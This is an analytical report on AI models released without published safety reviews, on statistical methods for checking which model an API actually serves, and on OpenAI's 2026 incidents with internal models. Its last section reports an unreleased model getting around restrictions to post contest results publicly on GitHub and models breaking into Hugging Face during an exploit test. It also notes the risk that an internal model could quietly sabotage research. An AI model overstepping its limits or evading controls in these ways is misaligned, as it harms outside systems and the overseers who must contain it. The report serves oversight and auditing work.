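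Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February, Nolan asked the Attorney General's office about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that officials aren't examining a case.

The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each of the three releases without tiers counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each of the four kinds of risk separately for each release would raise it to $12 million. Even for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a single $1 million penalty would be only 0.2% of that, so the publicity might matter more than the fine.

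## Models released without a safety review or report of their own

OpenAI had published a system card for each release disputed in California, and its critics objected to the contents. Other models have reached users with no report of their own. According to former OpenAI staff, one of them reached users in India before the body responsible for reviewing it had done so. In the later cases, outsiders could usually establish only that a report was missing, and several of the companies said they had run tests.

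### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level. OpenAI described the board in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023. The board did not rule on earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model. GPT-4 was the first model that needed its approval. No regulator took part, but this was full model-level review, and each company had some say over the other's releases.

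In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the magazine, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

Former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell gave a similar account a month later, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its original mission. Campbell, who worked on the AGI readiness team until 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk. She was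 worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need a process that people reliably followed once its models became more powerful.

The directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI learned of "the breach" in India by chance. An employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about it, according to the magazine's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the safety review "just was kind of completely ignored".

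Campbell's account is strong evidence because she worked at OpenAI when the test took place and gave her account in court, although Microsoft ran the test. McCauley heard about the test from someone else, so her account is first-hand only about how she learned of it. *The New Yorker* says Microsoft deployed an early version of ChatGPT, while Campbell said it was a version of GPT-4. They probably mean the same chatbot, but an investigator would need to identify the exact version before looking for its review.

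This is the clearest case so far of an unreviewed AI model in the strict sense, because the companies' process required a review and real users had the model before the review took place. It also shows a weakness in joint review. If both companies can run a model, either can start using it without asking the other, and the reviewers may find out only afterwards.

### What Altman told the directors

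The directors also received wrong information about other reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

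OpenAI may have held back the other two enhancements, so this account doesn't show that the company released them without approval. Even so, it shows why directors shouldn't rely on a chief executive for the status of a review. OpenAI's directors could have asked the safety board for a dated list of its decisions and compared it with a list of what was already available to users.

Even a genuine approval in 2022 might have been weak evidence that a model was safe. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She also compared building AI models to alchemy, with no settled way to test whether a model is safe.

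The evidence about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, is much weaker. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo told an expert witness that he expected to prove this, and the witness answered assuming it was true.

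Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a related accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023. In one section, he wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought the safety board's review was needed. But according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Murati had supplied all the screenshots in that section, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. When a lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, Sutskever said he did not know. He added that he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

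His memo and Murati's testimony are therefore largely one source. Murati knew what Altman had told her, but not necessarily whether the board had reviewed the model. The board's records could settle that. Some accounts of the trial also conflate this episode with the India test, which took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo's release.

Under cross-examination, Altman denied the broader charge that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with him and OpenAI, and that Musk said he would appeal. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's founding mission, so the verdict doesn't establish whether anyone reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

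The India test was one of the reasons the directors briefly fired Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence in the information they received from the company. They had depended on Altman, and on an employee's remark after a meeting, to learn which models were in use.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, without a model card. Reporters at *Fortune* asked why. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the release with promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was supposed to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Google made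 similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a technical report in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained too little detail to judge the risks.

Google published the report late, but its claim to have tested the model before release is plausible, because a company could hardly plan, run and write up a full set of tests in three weeks, though it could do a few. A late report can show that testing came before release only if it gives the date of each test and identifies the version tested. The EU's code of practice, published that July, allows a similar delay if the regulator gets an interim report.

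Google could also have said whether an outside institute had evaluated the model. It had given earlier Gemini models to the British government's AI safety institute for evaluation, but did not answer when the reporters asked whether the British or American institute had received this one. Confirmation from either institute would have shown that at least one review took place, even if the results stayed secret.

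Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had also published late, releasing Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before its system card. Google's and OpenAI's safety reports were both missing on the day of release but available two months later, so a record of missing reports needs the date of each check.

### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in three sizes (full, mini and nano) through its API without a system card, the report that describes a model's safety testing. The models beat some existing models at programming. When journalists asked about the missing card, a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate one.

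Google had promised a report later, while OpenAI said it would not publish one. The spokesperson's answer covered only publication, so OpenAI may have done a thorough private assessment, a limited one, or none.

The reasoning makes sense if "frontier" means capable of something dangerous that earlier models couldn't do. A cheaper, weaker model adds little risk if a stronger one with a published review is already on sale. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as frontier, and a model can be ordinary overall and still lead in one field, as o1-mini did in mathematics and coding. OpenAI could have made its claim checkable with a short table comparing GPT-4.1's score on each dangerous capability it tests for with that of a stronger model it had already reviewed.

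### Grok 4: tests without results

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card and did not reply when asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Hendrycks gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

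If Hendrycks was right, critics could fairly accuse xAI of publishing nothing, but not of skipping its tests. He knew the company from the inside, but his statement is hard to use as evidence because he had a reason to defend xAI and nobody can compare an unpublished score with a limit.

A month later, in August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Because xAI had disclosed both the limit and the score, readers could judge the argument for themselves, which they could not do with Grok 4.

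### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI also sells much slower, more expensive "Pro" versions of its main models. On 5 March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, but the system card covered only Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, had no system card of its own either.

Two outside researchers discovered the gap by accident while evaluating Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. They wanted to compare it with GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark, but the AI agent running the test chose GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake and spent about $6,000 of their computing budget. GPT-5.2 Pro did surprisingly well. On Fig-QA, the section on reading scientific figures, it scored around 78% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers then looked for OpenAI's own safety results to check theirs against and found none for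 the Pro version.

They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro was the best model available for at least some biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons for about eight weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. This is a guess based on one accidental run. They had no biology results of their own for GPT-5.4 Pro, so they relied on OpenAI's published general benchmark scores, which suggested that it led in several areas, including web browsing and difficult academic questions.

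The researchers did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI runs its models on its own computers, and its filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons would normally apply to Pro too. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably tested Pro less thoroughly than Thinking, but they acknowledged that it might have run tests without publishing them.

They also corrected their original claim that nobody seemed to have noticed the problem before, after a reader pointed out that people had complained about it since o3-pro in 2025. OpenAI replied at the time that o3's system card gave full safety details because o3-pro used the same underlying model.

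In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explained why it did not repeat most safety tests on the Pro version. GPT-5 Pro was the ordinary model with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel, so OpenAI treated the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies". It did test the Pro version on biology, because the ordinary model was close to the "high" risk threshold there and extra computation could raise its scores. OpenAI does not appear to have given such an explicit explanation for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro.

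Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was unimpressed by the answer on o3-pro. He argued that a system card should cover the whole system, not just the model inside it. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and was short of time, it should have said so. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's scores on the same charts as o3's.

### How much extra attempts can matter

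Outsiders think the later Pro versions probably work by making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. This could matter to a safety test because repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a dangerous problem 10% of the time would solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, that chance would be only about 10%.

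Real gains are smaller because a model often repeats the same mistake, and whatever chooses between the answers can pick a wrong one. Extra attempts add nothing if the model can never solve the problem, and they help most when the ordinary model already succeeds occasionally.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that a determined user could ask the ordinary model the same question ten times and pick the best answer, so a proper review of that model should already allow for this. If it did, releasing Pro would add convenience but little new danger. The results would be much weaker evidence about Pro if the reviewers counted only first answers. It is therefore useful to ask OpenAI how many attempts its testers allowed and how they chose between the answers.

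Outsiders can partly check whether Pro is the reviewed model with more computation. They could ask GPT-5.4 Thinking the same question many times, have another model choose the best answer, and compare the results with Pro's answers and with single answers from Thinking. They couldn't copy OpenAI's method exactly, because the company hides the model's full reasoning. But if the chosen answers scored about the same as Pro's, that would support the view that Pro is the reviewed model with more computation.

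### Gemini 3 Deep Think: an answer that changed

Google made a similar argument about a much larger jump in performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

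The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the complaints against OpenAI in California, asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for Deep Think. According to Gallagher, who gives the group's side of the exchange, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done additional safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch.

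A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, the public had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation.

The timing makes that inference reasonable but doesn't prove it. The two benchmark scores don't prove it either, because they compare a mode that thinks for longer with an ordinary model, and the extra thinking would account for some of the difference. Comparing the update with the previous version of Deep Think, at the same amount of computation, would isolate the effect of whatever Google changed. Tests that compare the outputs of two services might also have shown whether they ran on the same model.

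Google's two answers are compatible, since it could have relied mainly on the old evaluation and run a few more tests. But in the first answer, Google implied that the old evaluation was enough. The second is more reassuring, yet Google gave no results with it, so outsiders again had to trust the company. They still can't conclude that Google skipped a review.

California's SB 53 was in force by then. If Deep Think was Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would probably have counted as a new model that needed a published report. GPT-5.4 Pro is less clear, because OpenAI could describe it as a setting rather than a new model.

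### When a close variant needs no full review

The best argument for the companies is that repeating a full review for every variant would waste time they could spend on models that are really new. The EU's code suggests a minimum of 20 business days per assessment, so the hypothetical firm with 40 variants a year would need 800 business days, or more than three years, to assess them one after another. It could run some assessments in parallel, but most of the results would probably be much the same as before.

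The argument that an older review covers a similar model fits o3-pro, which OpenAI said used the same underlying model as o3. It would also fit Deep Think if Google's first answer was right. It fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, because that model was a new flagship and Google never claimed that an older review covered it. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't advanced enough to need a card, not that it closely resembled a model that had one.

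To support the argument, a company should first show that the variant has the same weights as the model it reviewed. It can compute a digital fingerprint of the weight files at the review and again when it deploys the variant. Matching fingerprints would show that the weights had not changed. They would not cover the settings, tools or safeguards, so the company would have to record those separately.

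It should then measure how much the changed setting improves the model at dangerous tasks. Suppose a firm's limit on a biology test is 60%, and the reviewed model scored 25%. The firm tries the new setting on 50 questions chosen at random and gets 30%. With so few questions, the true figure could easily be 13 points higher or lower, but even 43% would be well below the limit. If the reviewed model had scored 55% and the new setting 60%, the same check couldn't show whether the true figure was below the limit, and the firm would need a full test.

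OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5, retesting the Pro version only where the ordinary model was near a threshold, which suggests the company did not think similarity between the models was always enough. The method works less well for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users, which may not rise steadily with capability. To check for that, a firm would need to run at least a sample of its behavioural tests on the variant.

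Finally, before release, somebody at the firm should write down which review it is relying on, what has changed, what the quick tests found and who agreed to the decision. One page would be enough. If Google had published such a page with the Deep Think update, the Midas Project would not have needed two rounds of questions to find out what the company had tested.

### Matching every name to a report

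Outsiders can find many of these gaps without special access. The first step is to list every model a developer offers, using its price list, API documentation, app menu and release notes. Cloud companies that resell the models compile their own catalogues, which can include names missing from the developer's pages. Each entry in the list should include the exact version name, the setting (such as "Pro" or "Deep Think"), and the date.

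The second step is to find the report for each entry and read which version and setting the testers used. A similar name isn't enough. Someone who searched for "GPT-5.4 system card" would find one and could easily assume that it covered Pro. The result for these releases would look like this:

| Model on offer | Published report at release | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | None; one followed in April | When did each test finish? |
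| GPT-4.1, full, mini and nano (April 2025) | None | Which reviewed model is at least as capable at every dangerous task? |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | None of its own | Does it use the same weights as the ordinary model? |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro's, according to Google | What were the results of the additional evaluations? |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | GPT-5.4 Thinking's only | How many attempts did the testers allow per question? |

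The developer's answer is often informative. In its replies about Deep Think, Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which gave the Midas Project a specific claim to check against later events. Whoever keeps the list should save dated copies of the pages, since a company can add a report or reword an explanation later.

Outsiders can also run tests when a report is missing. The two researchers who came across GPT-5.2 Pro recommended that an existing organisation set up a team of one to three people to assess important models soon after release. The main obstacle is money. If each benchmark cost as much as their accidental run, ten would cost $60,000 per model, which a foundation could afford for a few models a year. Such tests would show what the model can do, but only after release, and could not show what the developer knew beforehand.

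Matching model names to reports covers only what a company openly sells. For the hypothetical firm, it would reach at most the 16 new and modified releases and none of the 24 internal variants. It would also have missed the test in India, where the model ran inside a search engine without users' knowledge. If a developer replaces a model but keeps its name, the list will still show the old model's report beside it.

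## Identifying a served model from its outputs

When a company replaces a model without announcing it, the service's answers usually change. An outsider can test whether the public is using the reviewed model by comparing the service's answers with that model's. Most research on these methods is about resellers who cheat their customers, but the methods also apply to a developer's own service if the tester has answers from the reviewed model.

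*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, distinguishes two changes that can make an audit out of date while the model keeps its name. In "version drift", the provider changes how it delivers the same model. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model, or redirects requests to another one. Product drift is the bigger worry for a safety review, but both kinds can change the model's answers.

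### The original test

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time, and one odd answer isn't enough to show that a different model produced it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared many answers from a trusted copy of a model with many from the service they were testing, to judge whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

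In their main experiments they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia in one of five languages. They cut the answers off at 50 tokens and collected an average of ten per prompt, or 250 from each side. They measured the difference between the two sets by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

P is the reference model and Q is the service. p and p′ are two separate answers from P to the same prompt, q and q′ are two from Q, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If P and Q are the same model, an answer from P is as similar on average to an answer from Q as to another answer from P, so the MMD is zero. If the models differ, an answer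 from P and one from Q usually match at fewer positions than two answers from the same model, and the MMD is positive.

Two samples from one model will also differ a little by chance, so the tester needs a p-value, the probability of getting a distance at least this large if the models are the same. If the tester can run the reference model, they can draw two samples from it 1,000 times and count how often the samples are at least that far apart. If they have only a fixed set of reference answers, they can use a permutation test, which pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance each time.

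### An example by hand

Suppose reviewers asked Atlas four times to name a colour and a fruit, and saved the answers. A year later, an outsider sends the same prompt to the public service four times.

| Answers kept from the review | Answers from the public service |
|---|---|
| red apple | green plum |
| red apple | green plum |
| red pear | green pear |
| blue apple | red plum |

A pair of answers scores one point if the colours match and another if the fruits match. The six pairs of review answers score 6 points in total, an average of 1. The six pairs from the service also average 1. The 16 pairs with one answer from each side score 4 points in total, an average of 0.25. The estimated MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5.

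There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into a first and a second group of four. Only the real division and its mirror image give a distance of 1.5 or more (the next largest is about 1.21), so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. This is below the usual 5% cut-off, so the outsider can conclude that the answers probably come from different distributions. Four answers from each side could never meet a 1% cut-off, because the real division and its mirror image always count and the p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/70.

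This kernel misses some differences between models. Suppose one model answers "red apple" half the time and "green pear" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "red pear" and "green apple". They never give the same answer, but the MMD is zero because each word is as common in each position for one model as for the other. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the kernel needs far fewer samples than kernels without it.

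### How well it worked

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that they had altered. They quantised some, storing the weights as lower-precision numbers, and added watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made, to others. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%, but results varied a lot. The test detected 8-bit quantisation every time in Llama 3.1 70B but only 8% of the time in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

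The test also detected further training more than half the time, even when the researchers had trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia. An outsider can therefore sometimes detect a change without having to guess what it was.

In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, where an endpoint is one model offered by one company. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and each endpoint was offered as one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The researchers counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, using the stricter 1% cut-off. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed, and no audit cost more than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

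Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. According to the paper, which discloses this connection, the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

### Providers that substitute only some answers

A dishonest provider can greatly weaken the MMD test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a quantised model answered 20% of requests. The paper also tested classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style. They could tell a quantised model from the original only about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name was also unreliable, because a provider can instruct it to give a false one.

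A provider can also recognise prompts from a well-known benchmark, send those to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses ordinary-looking prompts and sends each one only once. The tester scores the service's answer by how likely the genuine model was to choose its words, then ranks it among many of the genuine model's own answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so answers that keep landing near one end show that the models differ. With the same number of requests, this test had more statistical power than the MMD test in all the paper's comparisons, but the tester must be able to run the genuine model.

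Honest providers choose their own settings for randomness, repetition and default instructions, which can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, then counts the individual answers that still look very unlikely for the claimed model. On 26 honest endpoints, false alarms stayed below 7%. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 and also needed a few minutes of computing. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests detected nothing in the main comparison. The researchers work for TokenRhythm Technologies and chose how to adapt the earlier tests, so an independent comparison would be useful.

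Their hardest case, and the one that matters most for safety reviews, was a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform. The method detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. A complete replacement should usually be easier to detect, but even then Gao and colleagues could tell Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time, though they could always tell models from different families apart.

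### Fingerprints

Equality tests show only whether two sets of answers differ, but a fingerprint can suggest which model produced a set of answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint as a signature that distinguishes a model from others, drawn from features the model already has. Developers usually add watermarks deliberately. Someone with access to the weights can take the fingerprint directly from them, but an outsider has only the answers, so the result is less reliable.

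Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, fingerprinted 24 endpoints sold by three unofficial resellers of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of genuine endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

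Safety regulators cannot assume that a service with the right fingerprint behaves like the model that somebody tested. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint, yet they scored about 37% on a medical exam on which Google's own service scored 84%. Zhang and colleagues could not tell why.

Fingerprints also tend to miss the changes an outside reviewer cares about, because their designers often want them to survive small modifications so that a company can prove someone copied its model. The missed changes could include retraining a model after its review or removing some of its safeguards.

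### Watching an interface over time

An outsider who suspects that a service has silently replaced its model can compare its current outputs with earlier ones, without a copy of the model, but the repeated queries cost money. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by sending a single letter, "x", and requesting a single token in reply. Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the token itself. A permutation test on these probabilities could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test.

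The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14. They could not confirm any of the 37 because the providers they asked either did not reply or would not share details. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the necessary probabilities.

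*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The researchers look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. With randomness set as low as possible, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens starts to produce only one. They found such prompts on most of the 131 endpoints they tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods that rely on text alone.

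These methods can show that a service changed after monitoring began. If the company released the wrong model on the first day, every later check will show no change.

### Why a difference is not proof of a missed review

A provider can change a model's answers without changing the model, by using new hardware, different software, less precise number formats or a system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation). Mei and colleagues' method flagged one honest endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits because its operator openly added a system prompt. Bugs can also change the answers. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected the problem for weeks.

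*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. It reports different behaviour under a Claude model name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. In June the model used its extra reasoning on 59% of repeated questions, and in a later configuration it did so on all of them.

If the model really is different, someone must still ask the developer which review covers it, because that review may exist but be unpublished.

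A match also doesn't show that a model's safeguards are unchanged unless the test includes prompts that trigger them. For example, if a developer switches off a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the model can still continue Wikipedia articles exactly as before, because the filter never affected those outputs.

### How a regulator could use the test

Outsiders rarely have a reference for the most advanced models, because their developers keep the weights secret. Zhang and colleagues instead treated the official services as genuine, but a regulator checking the developer itself can't do that. The regulator could hold a copy of the reviewed model, but it would need expensive computers to run it and strong security to prevent theft.

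Using stored answers would be much cheaper. During the review, the regulator or an outside evaluator could give the model 1,000 secret prompts ten times each and keep the 10,000 answers, along with a record of the settings, system prompt and safeguards in use. On release day, it could buy access as an ordinary customer, repeat 25 of the prompts and run a permutation test to check whether the released model behaved like the reviewed one. Using 25 new prompts each time, it could run 40 checks. The EU's code requires at least five samples per test, but that minimum would be far too few for this purpose, and the developer collects the samples.

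*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which a trusted auditor holds secret verification material and checks only what users can see. A developer that knew the prompts or the regulator's account could send the regulator's requests to the reviewed model, so both should be kept secret. Buying access through several accounts would also help if the developer serves different versions to different customers.

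Weekly checks with a 5% cut-off would produce two or three false alarms a year for a model that never changed. The regulator should therefore follow a failed check with a second one that uses new prompts and more answers. If that fails too, the regulator could ask the developer what changed, when, and who reviewed the change.

It should also repeat some of the original safety tests to find out whether the change matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) covers changes in tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. It recommends first comparing two samples from the same model to see how much of the apparent change is noise.

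A cooperative developer could offer stronger evidence by running the model on chips that can certify which weights they have loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a busy server's token output by less than 3%. The regulator would have to trust the chip maker and would still need to know which weights the reviewers had tested.

The regulator can't buy access to internal variants, so it would need the firm's cooperation or a legal power to send them even one prompt.

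## Unreleased models used inside OpenAI in 2026

In 2026 outsiders learned about several OpenAI models they could not buy or test, mostly because the models had done something outside the company. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily cut off its own staff's access to an unreleased model. The next day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In November California sued the company over the break-in and other incidents, and alleged that there had been many more incidents than the public knew about.

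### Training, testing and using a model

Some of these episodes involved internal deployment, but in others OpenAI was still training or testing the model. A model that writes code for employees should already have passed whatever review the firm requires. A test of the model's hacking skills may be part of that review, so it has to happen before the review is complete. A full review during training would soon be out of date because the model keeps changing.

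Whether a model is being tested or already in use matters less to people outside the firm, because it can damage their computers just as easily in either case. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the July events to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

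Transformer also describes risks that would be harder to notice. Researchers often work with versions that have no safeguards, and a malicious employee could use one to plan a cyberattack. Developers rely on their current models to help build the next ones. A model could quietly sabotage that work by changing a few numbers or steering researchers towards unproductive ideas, and nobody outside the company would see it.

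### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

The model OpenAI withdrew was designed to work alone for very long periods. In May the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. It also deployed the model internally, letting some staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during this period that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The model therefore seems to have had a review, but one better suited to models that work for shorter periods.

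In one case, the model was competing in a public contest, with published records, to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, its internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around the restrictions that should have kept it off the internet. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it.

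OpenAI calls this case an internal evaluation but presents it as a lesson from internal use. Both descriptions may be right, since staff were testing and using the same model over the same period. A regulator whose rule covered only internal deployment would have to decide which description to use.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI stopped internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. It then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company gave no counts and acknowledged that the model might not misbehave the same way on a second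 run. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious problems.

OpenAI gave no dates for the GitHub incident or the pause. Transformer calculates that at least ten weeks passed between the incident and the disclosure, which puts the incident no later than about 11 May. In between, OpenAI publicised the model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. Without the date of the pause, outsiders can't work out how long staff kept using the model after the first warning.

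OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing the model. According to Transformer, no law required it to do so, and an employee said the withdrawal had slowed the company's own work. OpenAI's argument for limited, monitored use is also reasonable, since no fixed set of tests will predict everything a model does over several days.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls Internal Model 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use, also took part.

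In July OpenAI described the unreleased model as "pre-release". In August it said that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that only a small number of staff used it, for internal research. Outside investigators called it the "highly-persistent internal model". An auditor looking for the model's review would have to know that all three descriptions refer to the same model. The auditor would also want to know whether anyone had cleared it for staff to use in research, which is a separate decision from testing it.

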